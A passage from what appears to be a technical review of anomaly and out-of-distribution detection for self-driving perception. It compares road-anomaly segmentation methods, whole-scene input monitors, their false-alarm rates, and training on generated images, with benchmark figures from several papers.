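SynBoost, from 2021, also gives the comparison network two measures of how uncertain the segmentation network is at each pixel, and a map of the differences between the two images in the features of a pretrained network. *Generalize or Detect?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists results for SynBoost and the method of Lis and colleagues. On the obstacle track, SynBoost had an AP of 71.3%, compared with 37.7% for the earlier method. On the anomaly track, AP rose only from 52.3% to 56.4%, while FPR95 worsened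 from 26% to 62%. On RoadAnomaly, SynBoost had an AP of 38.2% and an FPR95 of 65%, which means it flagged almost two thirds of the normal pixels.

These methods relied on older segmentation networks, so the results don't prove that resynthesis is a bad idea. Still, Zhao and colleagues report that interest in it has declined.

### Estimating density in feature space

Density models of raw pixels can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Most density-based detectors for road scenes therefore model the internal features of a segmentation network instead.

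DenseHybrid (2022) combines a density estimate with a classifier. For each pixel it computes

s(x) = ln P(out | x) − ln p(x)

A pixel's outlier score is ln P(out | x) − ln p(x), where P(out | x) is the classifier's probability that the pixel belongs to an outlier and p(x) is an unnormalised density under the training data. A pixel with P = 0.5 and p = 0.01 scores −0.7 + 4.6 = 3.9, while a typical road pixel with P = 0.01 and p = 1 scores −4.6. A low density can raise the score of an object that the classifier misses, and a high outlier probability can compensate for a density that is too high.

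The classifier needs examples of outliers, so DenseHybrid pastes objects from other photographs into street scenes, a practice called outlier exposure. Gao and colleagues report that DenseHybrid has an average precision of 78.0% on the anomaly track but only 31.4% on RoadAnomaly.

*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (Galesso, Schröppel and colleagues, 2024) lists two related methods. GMMSeg models the features of each class as a mixture of Gaussians and has an AP of 57.7% on RoadAnomaly. NFlowJS uses a normalizing flow to generate artificial outliers for training, and has an AP of 56.9% on the anomaly track and 85.5% on the obstacle track.

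Newer methods estimate densities on the features of DINOv2, the vision foundation model that also improved segmentation in bad weather. UEM computes a likelihood ratio and needs outliers for training. PixOOD, which needs no outliers, projects the features into two dimensions and estimates how likely each point is under familiar and unfamiliar data. Mu and colleagues list APs on RoadAnomaly of 92.9% for UEM and 96.4% for PixOOD, the highest in their table. Neither method generates images, but both show that density can be a good anomaly score when the features are good enough.

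### Diffusion on single feature vectors

Galesso and colleagues introduced DOoD, a detector that applies a diffusion model to features. A segmentation network trained on Cityscapes turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing one small square of the image. The diffusion model learns the distribution of these vectors from the training images alone. For a new image, DOoD adds noise to every vector and uses the diffusion model to predict that noise. The prediction should be accurate only for vectors similar to those from the training images.

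Working on features also avoids a practical problem, since full-size street images are too large for the direct use of a diffusion model.

A diffusion model for images usually has a convolutional network called a U-Net, which uses neighbouring positions to predict what belongs at each one. This harms anomaly detection because neighbouring feature vectors are strongly correlated, so a U-Net can infer the middle of an unfamiliar object from the vectors around it and predict the noise there correctly. In experiments by Galesso and colleagues, the U-Net's anomaly scores were high at the edge of an object and too low inside. They replaced the U-Net with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple network that processes each vector separately, and AP on RoadAnomaly rose from 67.3% to 84.7%.

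The anomaly score depends on the angle between the added noise e and the predicted noise ê:

score = −(e · ê) / (‖e‖ · ‖ê‖)

The score is −1 if both point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

One can work this out by hand in two dimensions. Suppose that all familiar vectors lie very close to (1, 0), the noise level a_t is 0.64, and the noise e is (0, 1). The noisy vector is then 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise. Multiplying by 0.8 moves the familiar vectors close to (0.8, 0). A well-trained diffusion model computes its prediction as if every noisy vector started there, so the predicted noise points from (0.8, 0) to the noisy vector.

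| | Familiar vector | Unfamiliar vector |
|---|---|---|
| Original position | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Position after noise | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| Direction of predicted noise | (0, 0.6) | (−1.6, 0.6) |
| Angle to the added noise | 0° | 69° |
| Anomaly score | −1 | −0.35 |

For the unfamiliar vector, the model mistakes the distance from the familiar vectors for noise, which turns its prediction away from the true direction.

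If the noise in the example had been (−1, 0), it would have pointed directly away from the familiar vectors, and the unfamiliar vector would also have scored −1. This weakness matters less in practice because real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, where random noise is almost always nearly perpendicular to any given direction. But real familiar vectors do not all lie at one point, so the model makes some error on them too. The method works only if the error is larger for unfamiliar vectors.

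DOoD repeats the calculation at the 25 lowest noise levels and adds up the scores, giving more weight to the higher levels. These calculations can run in parallel, whereas a full reconstruction has to remove the noise step by step. DOoD then averages the result with the segmentation network's uncertainty.

Galesso and colleagues compared the angle with the squared error of the predicted noise and the error of a full reconstruction. At the lowest noise level, AP on RoadAnomaly was 86.7% for the angle, 78.9% for the squared error and 52.5% for reconstruction. With the best noise level for each, the angle and the squared error both reached 86.7%, and reconstruction reached 84.6%. The main benefit of the angle is therefore that developers don't need to find the right noise level, which they can't tune on anomalies that nobody has seen yet.

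The full detector has an AP of 89.1% and an FPR95 of 8.8% on RoadAnomaly. It does worse on small objects, which Galesso and colleagues attribute to the coarse grid of feature vectors. Its AP on the obstacle track is 64.3%, compared with 87.9% for RbA without outlier training.

### Training on generated outliers

Gao and colleagues use a generative model only during training, aiming to resolve a conflict between recognising familiar objects in new conditions and detecting unknown ones. A network trained to handle new weather tends to mistake unknown objects for familiar ones, while a detector trained on outliers tends to flag familiar objects that look different, such as cars in an unusual colour.

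ACDC-POC is a set of 200 ACDC images into which a generative model has inserted unknown objects. In tests on this set, varying the colours, blur and contrast of the training images raised a segmentation network's mIoU from 46.9% to 48.6% but lowered its AP for anomalies from 3.9% to 2.1%. PEBAL, a detector trained with outlier exposure, had a higher AP of 20.7% but a lower mIoU of 45.6%.

Gao and colleagues generate training images in which the weather and the objects change together. They take the label map of a Cityscapes image and paste in the outline of an object that has no Cityscapes class, such as a sofa. A diffusion model then generates a whole new image from the altered map, using a text prompt that specifies the object, one of 100 cities, the weather and the time of day. Because the model generates the sofa and the street in one step, the lighting on both should match, and a detector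 cannot simply learn to recognise the edges of a pasted cut-out.

The generator often leaves the object out or draws a familiar one in its place. An automatic filter therefore segments the new object and discards the image if the segmented region overlaps too little with the intended outline. It also discards images in which a segmentation network confidently assigns the object to a known class. During training, the detector ignores the 20% of generated pixels that fit their labels worst.

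The training also pushes the anomaly score of an unknown object above the scores of known objects in both the original and the generated images, and it keeps the scores of known objects similar in both versions. A car in generated snow should score about as low as the same car in the original image, and a sofa in the snow should score higher than both.

Gao and colleagues tested the images and the training method in turn with Mask2Anomaly, a detector that normally learns from pasted objects:

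| Outliers | Training method | AP on RoadAnomaly | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted | Original | 79.7% | 13.5% |
| Generated | Original | 85.5% | 22.4% |
| Generated | New | 90.2% | 7.5% |

The generated images alone improved the ranking but caused many more false alarms. Adding the new training method brought false alarms below their original level. With RPL, another detector, the generated images alone raised AP by less than one point and worsened FPR95 from 17.7% to 21.9%. More realistic outliers therefore have limited use without a training method suited to them.

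The variety of weather seems to matter more than generating everything in one step. With the new training method, AP was 83.7% when generated objects appeared only in the original scenes. It rose to 87.6% with a mix of images that had either new weather or new objects, and to 89.1% when each image had both but the generator added the object after the weather. Generating both in one step added only 1.1 points more.

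On ACDC-POC the detector did well in every kind of weather (AP, with FPR95 in brackets):

| Detector | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask2Anomaly | 83.9% (0.9%) | 75.9% (1.7%) | 71.0% (2.3%) | 75.8% (3.9%) |
| Gao and colleagues | 90.5% (0.9%) | 91.3% (0.3%) | 90.7% (0.6%) | 88.7% (0.4%) |

A generative model also made the anomalies in this test, so the detector might have learned to recognise traces of generation. One comparison is evidence against this, because Mask2Anomaly gained almost nothing from training on outliers made by the same method as those in the test. Its AP was 72.0% or 74.5%, depending on the version, compared with 73.8% when it was trained on pasted objects. On Fishyscapes Static, however, where the test objects are also cut-outs, training on pasted objects gave 90.5% and training on generated ones gave 85.7%, so the similarity between training and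 test outliers can influence the result.

### Detectors that generate nothing

RbA works with Mask2Former, a segmentation network that proposes about a hundred masks and estimates a class for each. For each pixel, RbA adds up the evidence for all known classes and flags the pixel if the total is low. It can be used without training on outliers, although a short round of such training improves it.

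The nearest-neighbour method cDNP stores feature vectors from the training images and measures how far each new vector is from the closest stored ones. OoDDINO combines pixel scores with Grounding DINO, a large object detector that accepts text prompts, to find bounding boxes for whole objects.

Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, ranked these detectors on RoadAnomaly. Several of their figures differ from those in other papers:

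| Detector | AP in this ranking | AP elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| OoDDINO | 95.2% | 87.1% (Mu and colleagues) |
| RbA | 90.3% | 78.5% without outliers, 85.4% with them (Galesso and colleagues) |
| DOoD | 89.1% | 89.1% (Galesso and colleagues) |
| cDNP | 85.6% | 85.6% (Galesso and colleagues) |
| SynBoost | 41.8% | 38.2% (Gao and colleagues) |

With the figures in the right-hand column, DOoD would rank first instead of third. The papers don't explain the differences, which may come from different versions of the detectors. The only safe conclusion is that all four newer detectors perform far better than SynBoost.

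The 2026 methods rely heavily on pretrained models. LARAD, Mu and colleagues' detector, uses DINOv2 and is trained partly on 6,000 images in which objects from the background of Cityscapes scenes appear on the road. This training, which requires no generative model, helps it detect familiar objects in the wrong place. LARAD has an AP of 94.1% and an FPR95 of 4.0% on RoadAnomaly, and processes about 14 images per second on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

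*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to the detector Mask2Anomaly. The combined detector compares image features with the names of the known classes, which should keep it from flagging an unusual sky or tree. On the anomaly track, AP rose from 88.7% to 95.1% and FPR95 fell from 14.6% to 3.5%. On RoadAnomaly, the two detectors were nearly equal, at 79.2% and 79.7%. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, AP rose from 46.0% to 69.5%, but FPR95 nearly doubled, from 4.4% to 8.4%.

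*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) also uses CLIP, but without any training. The method outlines the road and looks for gaps in the area that Mask2Former labels as road. CLIP then checks whether the object in each gap belongs to a known class, and the method flags it as an anomaly if it does not.

Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, instead use SAM 2, a general segmentation model, to outline the road. Areas within the road where SAM 2 has low confidence become candidate obstacles. A second model estimates depth, and the method discards candidates level with the surrounding road, such as manhole covers. It may therefore also discard flat hazards, such as oil spills. Its AP is 71.5% on Lost and Found.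 On the obstacle track its AP is 51.3%, well above that of the simple uncertainty measures used for comparison. On the anomaly track, where objects can be anywhere, it is only 14.6%.

### How much comes from generation

The clearest comparison is by Galesso and colleagues, who tested DOoD, which uses a diffusion model, and cDNP, which uses nearest-neighbour distances, on features from the same segmentation network. On RoadAnomaly, the network's own uncertainty gave an average precision of 63.5%, compared with 85.6% for cDNP and 89.1% for DOoD. cDNP thus achieved 86% of DOoD's improvement without a generative model, so most of the improvement came from the features.

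The advantage of diffusion also depends on the test. DOoD does worse than cDNP on the obstacle track, with an AP of 64.3% against 72.7%, but much better on WD-Pascal, a set of road scenes in adverse conditions, where it reaches 81.6% against 68.6% for cDNP and 73.0% for RbA. The WD-Pascal result is the best evidence that a diffusion model can add something useful, but it comes from a single test.

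Better pretrained features seem to bring gains at least as large. The top three detectors in Mu and colleagues' RoadAnomaly table, PixOOD, LARAD and UEM, all use DINOv2. The simplest version of LARAD, trained only with pasted objects, had an AP of 89.4%. Gao and colleagues needed generated outliers and a new training method to reach 90.2% with ResNet-50, a much smaller network.

A large pretrained network is not enough, however, because the way a detector turns features into a score also matters. Nayal and colleagues grouped the features of InternImage-L, a segmentation network with 256 million parameters, into clusters and flagged those with low confidence. This gave an AP of only 50.0% and an FPR95 of 62% on RoadAnomaly.

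When the weather changes too, the evidence for training on generated outliers is stronger than the evidence for DOoD's diffusion score. Gao and colleagues trained Mask2Former on generated outliers and compared it with ordinary outlier training that also varied the colours and sharpness of the images. The generated images raised AP from 82.8% to 90.4% on ACDC-POC and from 25.4% to 45.7% on MUAD, a set of computer-rendered road scenes. The training methods also differed partly, so generation does not account for the whole gain. To find out whether generation still helps with today's features, researchers would have to train the same DINOv2 detector with pasted and with generated objects, and compare diffusion with nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features.

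### Small samples, road surfaces and empty roads

RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, so a few difficult ones can change the ranking. Galesso and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by scoring ten random subsets, each with 90% of the images. DOoD's AP was 89.2% with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and cDNP's was 85.2% with a standard deviation of 0.9. These standard deviations understate the uncertainty because the subsets share most of their images. For a simple average, the standard deviation between such subsets is a third of the true sampling error. If the same holds roughly for AP, the errors are about 2 and 3 points, compared with a difference of 4 points between the detectors. Because both detectors were tested on the same images, the difference may be more certain than it would be with independent errors of this size.

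Some detectors do well on RoadAnomaly and badly on the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, or the reverse, even though the two sets overlap:

| Detector | AP on RoadAnomaly | AP on the anomaly track |
|---|---|---|
| PixOOD | 96.4% | 68.9% |
| JSRNet | 94.4% | 33.6% |
| DOoD | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| He and colleagues | 79.2% | 95.1% |
| DenseHybrid | 31.4% | 78.0% |

Other detectors, such as LARAD, do well on both. JSRNet learns to reconstruct the road surface and flags whatever it cannot reconstruct, so it has little basis for judging objects off the road. The method by Varghese and colleagues has the same limitation by design. This may be acceptable for a car that needs to brake for obstacles in its lane, but the detector depends on finding the road correctly. When Varghese and colleagues removed the instruction that the road lies in the lower 70% of the image, AP on Lost and Found fell from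 71.1% to 24.5%.

Developers can also tune a method to the benchmarks without training on them. For example, He and colleagues acknowledge that they adjusted the weights of their three scores by hand on several datasets. Yan and Elger's method uses four Mask2Former masks that earlier researchers found to respond to anomalies, and the index numbers of those masks apply only to one trained network.

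Galesso and colleagues tested the detectors outside driving with ADE-OoD, a set of 111 indoor and outdoor images with 150 known classes. Mask2Anomaly's AP was 18.2%, down from 79.7% on RoadAnomaly. RbA had the highest AP, 66.8%, but an FPR95 of 82%, while DOoD had an AP of 63.0% and an FPR95 of 37%. Self-driving cars don't need to handle indoor scenes, but the results suggest that several detectors depend on the limited variety of street scenes. Unfamiliar scenery can cause false alarms on roads too. Mu and colleagues show an example in which LARAD flags distant mountains, which were missing from its training images.

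Anomalies are also far more common in the benchmarks than on real roads. Every image in the anomaly track contains at least one, and Fishyscapes Lost & Found excludes images without any. Suppose a detector finds 95% of anomalous pixels and wrongly flags 4% of normal ones, about the rate for LARAD on RoadAnomaly. If anomalies cover 10% of all pixels, 73% of the flagged pixels are anomalous. If they cover one pixel in 10,000, which is still more than in ordinary driving, only 0.24% of the flagged pixels are anomalous.

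## Tests of monitors that judge the whole scene

A pixel-level anomaly detector makes about two million decisions for every camera frame, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A whole-scene monitor makes only one decision per frame, raising an alarm when a single score suggests that the frame is unlike the training data. It cannot show where an unfamiliar object is, but it can respond to fog or darkness, which affect the whole image. Tesla's degradation detection system has a similar but narrower task.

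### Reconstruction error

An older generative approach scores a frame by how badly an autoencoder, trained only on familiar frames, reconstructs it.

Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, tested this idea on Synthia, a collection of computer-rendered street videos. They trained a segmentation network on 2,392 frames, all set at dawn. They then froze it and added a second decoder that rebuilds the input image from the network's internal features. Their score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

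PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. The typical error is 10% of the brightness range at 20 decibels and 22% at 13 decibels.

New dawn frames mostly scored between 18 and 22 decibels. Frames from other seasons, weather and times of day mostly scored between 13 and 20, so a single frame at 19 decibels could belong to either group. When Sämann and Gross averaged the score over 50 consecutive frames, the two groups no longer overlapped.

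This perfect result is weak evidence that the monitor would work on real roads. The 1,775 familiar test frames make only 35 groups of 50, all from two video sequences. Even if the groups were independent, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 8% would raise no false alarms on 35 groups about one time in twenty. At one group every ten seconds, it would raise 29 false alarms an hour. Rendered weather probably also varies less than real weather. Every test group was entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar, whereas a real car may drive gradually into mist. The ten-second delay also matters, because a car at 60 miles per hour covers about 270 metres in that time.

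Reconstruction error also depends on how much detail a frame contains. An autoencoder may reconstruct a foggy street, which has little detail, more accurately than a familiar street full of leaves and cobblestones. Small objects barely affect the score. Suppose a sofa covers 2,000 of two million pixels, and the squared error there is ten times the average elsewhere. The sofa raises the MSE by 0.9% and lowers the PSNR by 0.04 decibels, while the PSNR of familiar frames varies by about four decibels.

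In the CARLA driving simulator, Hell and colleagues found that scoring a variational autoencoder by likelihood regret worked better than using its usual score, according to Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024) in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*.

### Density models on foundation features

In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Mert Keser and colleagues built a monitor that models the features from a vision foundation model instead of the pixels. The foundation model's image encoder turns each frame into one vector, typically of 512 to 1,536 numbers. The monitor learns the distribution of these vectors in familiar frames and gives a low score to a new frame whose vector is improbable under that distribution. It does not need access to the perception network.

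The benchmark covers 19 encoders from four families: CLIP, Grounding DINO, DINOv2 and its predecessor DINO. It combines them with five ways of scoring a vector f:

- **Pairwise similarity** is the average cosine of the angle between f and every training vector.
- **Mean similarity** compares f only with the average training vector, which is much faster. If all vectors are first scaled to the same length, both methods rank frames identically.
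- **A one-class support vector machine** learns a boundary that separates the training vectors from the origin by the widest possible margin, and scores f by its position relative to that boundary.
- **A Gaussian mixture** describes the training vectors as K overlapping bell-shaped clusters.
- **A normalizing flow** learns a reversible map g that turns the training vectors into a standard bell curve.

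The mixture score is

log p(f) = log [ π₁ · N(f; μ₁, C₁) + … + π_K · N(f; μ_K, C_K) ]

where π_k is the share of the data in cluster k, and N(f; μ_k, C_k) is the density at f of a Gaussian with mean μ_k and covariance matrix C_k. The matrix records how the features vary together. For vectors of 768 numbers, each cluster has almost 300,000 parameters, so Keser and colleagues chose K with a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

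The flow score is

log p(f) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J|

where J again holds the derivatives of g. The flow consists of layers that split the vector into halves x₁ and x₂. Each layer leaves x₁ alone and changes x₂ to x₂ · exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), where s and t are small neural networks. The last term of the score is then just the sum of the outputs of s over all layers.

Suppose a single layer acts on two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that for x₁ = 1 the networks give s = −0.69 and t = −1. The layer then halves x₂ and subtracts 1. The vector (1, 3) becomes (1, 0.5) and has a log-density of −3.2, while (1, 9) becomes (1, 3.5) and has a log-density of −9.2. The layer has in effect learned that when the first number is 1, the second is usually about 2, give or take 2, so 9 is suspicious.

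### Results by type of shift

Keser and colleagues count familiar frames as the positive case, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar frames the monitor misses at a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows this share for the Swin-B version of Grounding DINO and for CLIP's largest ResNet, RN50x64:

| Unfamiliar frames | Grounding DINO, mixture | Grounding DINO, flow | CLIP, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
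| Real obstacles (Lost and Found) | 32% | 16% | 23% |
| Generated objects in Cityscapes | 58% | 2% | 53% |
| Light artificial fog | 79% | 36% | 76% |
| Heavy artificial fog | 17% | 0% | 26% |
| Artificial lens flare | 26% | 5% | 62% |
| Artificial raindrops on the lens | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| ACDC fog | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| ACDC night | 10% | 2% | 13% |
| ACDC rain | 60% | 35% | 26% |
| ACDC snow | 24% | 4% | 5% |
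| SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 1% | 0% | 0% |

For new objects, Grounding DINO with a flow had an AUROC of 0.95 on Lost and Found and 0.99 on the generated objects. For changed conditions, its AUROC ranged from 0.86 in light artificial fog to 1.00 in heavy fog. It was 0.89 in ACDC rain, but the monitor still missed a third of the frames. Many of those frames show wet roads after the rain has stopped, so the change is subtle. The benchmark gives only FPR95 for the last two datasets, which combine new objects with new surroundings.

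No density model was best for every encoder, and a more flexible model was not always a better monitor. On Lost and Found, the more flexible flow had half the mixture's miss rate with Grounding DINO, but with CLIP's RN50x64 it missed 37%, compared with 23% for the mixture.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of how a density model that fits familiar data worse can detect unfamiliar data better. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred on 0 fits the familiar inputs perfectly, but it gives −2 and 2 the same anomaly score, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits them terribly, but it gives larger numbers higher anomaly scores, and its AUROC is 0.92. Li and colleagues found the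 same pattern in the features of an ImageNet classifier, where detection improved steadily as they made a Gaussian mixture fit the familiar data less well.

Unfamiliar inputs may also differ from familiar ones in only a few features, and the other features can hide the difference. When Li and colleagues used examples of the unfamiliar images to choose the most useful combinations of features, AUROC rose by over 10 points on average. But the best combinations for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs the car will encounter cannot make this choice. These experiments used everyday photographs, not street scenes.

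### Comparison with seven other methods

Keser and colleagues also tested seven existing detectors that use the internal features, outputs or gradients of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. Six did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.42 and 0.77 across four tests. The exception was GradNorm, which measures the size of the network's gradients. It missed 6% of frames with heavy artificial fog and none with artificial raindrops, but it missed 43% of frames from Lost and Found and 94% of frames with generated objects.

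The advantage of the foundation models is less clear than it appears in the headline results, because the seven detectors used a ResNet-50 and the best monitor used the larger Swin-B. With CLIP's ResNet-50 and a mixture, the monitor missed 36% of Lost and Found frames, only slightly fewer than GradNorm, and 47% of frames in heavy fog, far more than GradNorm. The heavy-fog miss rates reported for a flow on the same encoder are inconsistent, at 53% in the main comparison and 23% in the appendix.

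Broad pretraining seems to matter most for new objects. A Swin-B trained only on ImageNet missed 53% of frames with generated objects, while Grounding DINO, with the same kind of flow, missed 2%. The Swin-B missed only 5% of frames with artificial raindrops. Autoencoders trained on Cityscapes were the worst encoders. On the raindrop images, no combination of code size and density model had an AUROC above 0.63.

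Speed may limit the choice of encoder. On an A40 data-centre graphics card, Grounding DINO's Swin-B processed 16 full-resolution frames per second and CLIP's ResNet-50 processed 64. A car could use a slower encoder by checking only some of its frames or reducing their resolution.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the shift

A monitor that separates Cityscapes from the Indian Driving Dataset almost perfectly may have learned very little about danger. The two datasets differ in camera, country, buildings and vegetation as well as in traffic. The monitor could succeed by recognising the camera alone, and would then give a false alarm whenever a manufacturer changed a lens. Testing on Lost and Found has a milder form of this problem. The dataset was recorded on German streets in conditions similar to those in Cityscapes, but the test takes all its familiar frames from Cityscapes and all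 its unfamiliar ones from Lost and Found. Frames from the Lost and Found camera with no obstacle on the road would be a useful control.

Henriksson and colleagues show that switching datasets can change many things at once. They took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and tested them on other driving datasets. All three scored at least 80% mIoU on new Cityscapes images. They scored 71% to 75% on KITTI-360, which comes from another German city and has Cityscapes-style labels. They scored 53% to 69% on A2D2, which was also recorded in Germany but has more finely divided classes. Part of the drop on A2D2 may come from the difference in labels, which doesn't affect what a car sees.

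The best evidence against this objection comes from ACDC. Keser and colleagues trained a monitor on its clear-weather images and tested it on images of the same places in bad weather or at night, taken with the same camera model. Grounding DINO with a flow missed only 2% to 8% of frames in fog, snow and darkness. The fog, rain and snow images were taken through the windscreen, unlike the clear-weather and night images, so the monitor could have detected the windscreen instead of the weather. The windscreen is probably not an easy clue, though, since the monitor missed 35% of the rain frames.

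Editing Cityscapes images also keeps the camera and street the same, but may leave traces. Grounding DINO with a flow missed 2% of the generated objects added to these images but 16% of the Lost and Found frames, so it may have partly detected traces of the editing.

### Unfamiliar frames and dangerous frames

Even a monitor that detects the weather perfectly may not detect perception errors. The table sets the alarms from Grounding DINO with a flow beside the accuracy that Shapiro and colleagues' Rein network achieved on the same ACDC validation images:

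| Condition | Frames with an alarm | mIoU of the Rein network |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5% | 78.6% |
| Fog | 92% | 83.5% |
| Rain | 65% | 78.7% |
| Snow | 96% | 77.0% |
| Night | 98% | 57.8% |

At night, the alarms occur when the network is much less accurate. In snow they are almost as frequent, though the network loses only 1.6 points. The high score in fog may be due to easier scenes, and mIoU can remain high even when the network misses a pedestrian. Still, a car that stopped at every alarm would stop in snow that hardly affects its perception.

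Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, found a similar gap in a simple driving simulator. They added a constant to every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255, and compared a network's steering with that of the simulator's own controller. The steering was still acceptable after a shift of 40, borderline at 80 and useless at 120. Brightening one of two simulator frames by 40 reduced the overlap between their brightness histograms from 0.80 to 0.37. A monitor based on that overlap could therefore raise an alarm while the steering was still acceptable. The frames were recorded in advance, so small steering errors could not accumulate as they would in a moving car.

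In Sämann and Gross's test, the reconstruction score was misleading within the unfamiliar group. The segmentation network did much worse on unfamiliar frames overall, but among them, frames with better reconstructions had slightly lower mIoU.

Keser and colleagues compared familiarity with accuracy directly. They ran three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes on the Indian Driving Dataset, discarded the frames with the lowest density and measured mIoU on the rest:

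| Frames kept | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 43.6% | 45.9% | 34.2% |
| Most familiar 75% | 44.7% | 46.8% | 35.4% |
| Most familiar 50% | 46.9% | 48.4% | 36.6% |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.4% | 50.5% | 38.4% |

Familiarity thus predicts accuracy to some extent for all three networks, but the gain from filtering is modest. Discarding three quarters of the frames raises mIoU by 4 to 6 points, leaving it far below the roughly 80% that similar networks reach on Cityscapes. The experiment does not use the monitor's normal threshold, which would flag nearly every Indian frame. It also assumes that something else handles the discarded frames perfectly. Choosing the same number of frames by the segmentation network's own confidence would show whether a separate monitor adds anything.

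The link between the score and the errors can also weaken on images unlike the training data, where a monitor is most needed. Henriksson and colleagues scored each pixel by how far the network's output lay from its usual output for the predicted class. This score separated correct from incorrect pixels with an AUROC of 0.88 or 0.89 on new Cityscapes images, but only 0.61 to 0.73 on American images from BDD100K. They then measured what share of pixels each network could keep while holding its risk, defined as one minus the IoU of the accepted pixels, below 15%. The best network kept 93% of the pixels on KITTI-360's validation images and less than 1% on the American images. For one network, PSPNet, rejecting more pixels sometimes increased the risk, because it removed more correct pixels than incorrect ones. These results overstate how well the method would work in a car, because Henriksson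 and colleagues fitted the range of thresholds to each image separately, which a car could not do.

The DINOv2 encoder gives segmentation networks their high accuracy in bad weather, but monitors built on it performed poorly. Its largest version, with a flow, missed 46% of ACDC's fog frames and 54% of frames in heavy artificial fog. Features that change little in fog help a network find cars, but a monitor can't use them to detect the fog itself. If the perception network also uses DINOv2, some of those missed frames may be harmless. DINOv2 was also pretrained on ACDC and Cityscapes images, which may have affected the result.

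A defender of these monitors can reply that an alarm need not predict an error, because its purpose is to warn that the developer's test results may not apply to the current frame. HRNet, an older network, lost more than half its accuracy when tested on ACDC instead of Cityscapes, so alarms would have been justified there. We know that the Rein network scores well in snow only because people labelled snowy images and tested it on them. After such a test, developers can add the snowy frames to the monitor's training data so that it treats the tested conditions as familiar. They would then have to check that the monitor still detects other shifts.

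### False alarms per hour

The 5% false-alarm rate behind these results is far too high for a car. At 10 frames per second, a monitor checks 36,000 frames an hour and wrongly flags 1,800 of them. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is abnormal and the monitor catches 95% of those. In an average hour, it raises 3.4 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones, so about 0.2% of its alarms are correct.

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the alarms to be real. A stricter threshold would achieve this, but the monitor would also miss more abnormal frames. If the scores of familiar and abnormal frames follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 95% of abnormal frames at a 5% false-alarm rate catches only 33% at 0.01%.

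The usual test sets are also too small to verify such a low rate. The Cityscapes validation set has 500 images. A monitor that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true rate of 0.6%, or 216 false alarms an hour. Demonstrating a rate of 0.01% would take at least 30,000 independent familiar frames with no false alarms.

### Averaging over time

Averaging the score over several frames reduces random variation. If n frames vary independently, the standard deviation of their average is smaller by a factor of √n. If each pair of frames has a correlation of ρ, the factor is instead

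√[ n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ) ]

The table applies this to the bell-curve example, with one decision per second based on 10 frames. The threshold lies halfway between the two curves, so the miss rate equals the false-alarm rate:

| | Single frames | 10 independent frames | 10 frames, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | 3.3 | 10.4 | 3.4 |
| False-alarm rate per decision | 5% | 0.00001% | 4.2% |
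| False alarms per hour | 1,800 | 0.0004 | About 150 |

The problem would disappear if the frames were independent, but with a correlation of 0.9, the ten frames carry about as much information as 1.1 independent ones. False alarms fall mainly because the monitor makes one decision per second instead of ten.

Successive frames from a real drive show nearly the same street, so a tunnel or an unusual row of trees that causes a false alarm in one frame will probably cause one in the next. The 1,800 flagged frames would then come in runs. With an average run of 10 frames, the car would have 180 separate false alarms an hour, or one every 20 seconds.

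Correlation weakens as the car moves, so a longer average helps more, but it also delays the alarm and gives short events less weight. A fog bank that lasts for minutes can still dominate a ten-second average, but a sofa visible for one second before the car reaches it contributes only a tenth of that average, and the alarm may come after the collision.

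## Experiments that train on generated images

A monitor can flag an unfamiliar frame, but it doesn't help the perception network interpret it. Generative augmentation aims to improve the network itself by adding generated fog, darkness or rare objects to the training data. Training on real, labelled bad-weather images more than doubled HRNet's score on ACDC, but collecting such images means waiting for the weather, driving through it and labelling the results. Generated images are cheap and come with labels. The experiments show how much of the gain from real images they provide, and whether simpler methods provide as much.

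### From a clear image to a foggy one

These experiments usually start with a clear image that people have already labelled, then change the weather or lighting while trying to keep the labels valid. If the distance to every surface is known, a program can add fog with the standard formula. Night is harder to simulate because street lamps and headlights have to come on and light up the road around them, and no short formula covers this. Generative models learn such changes from examples instead.

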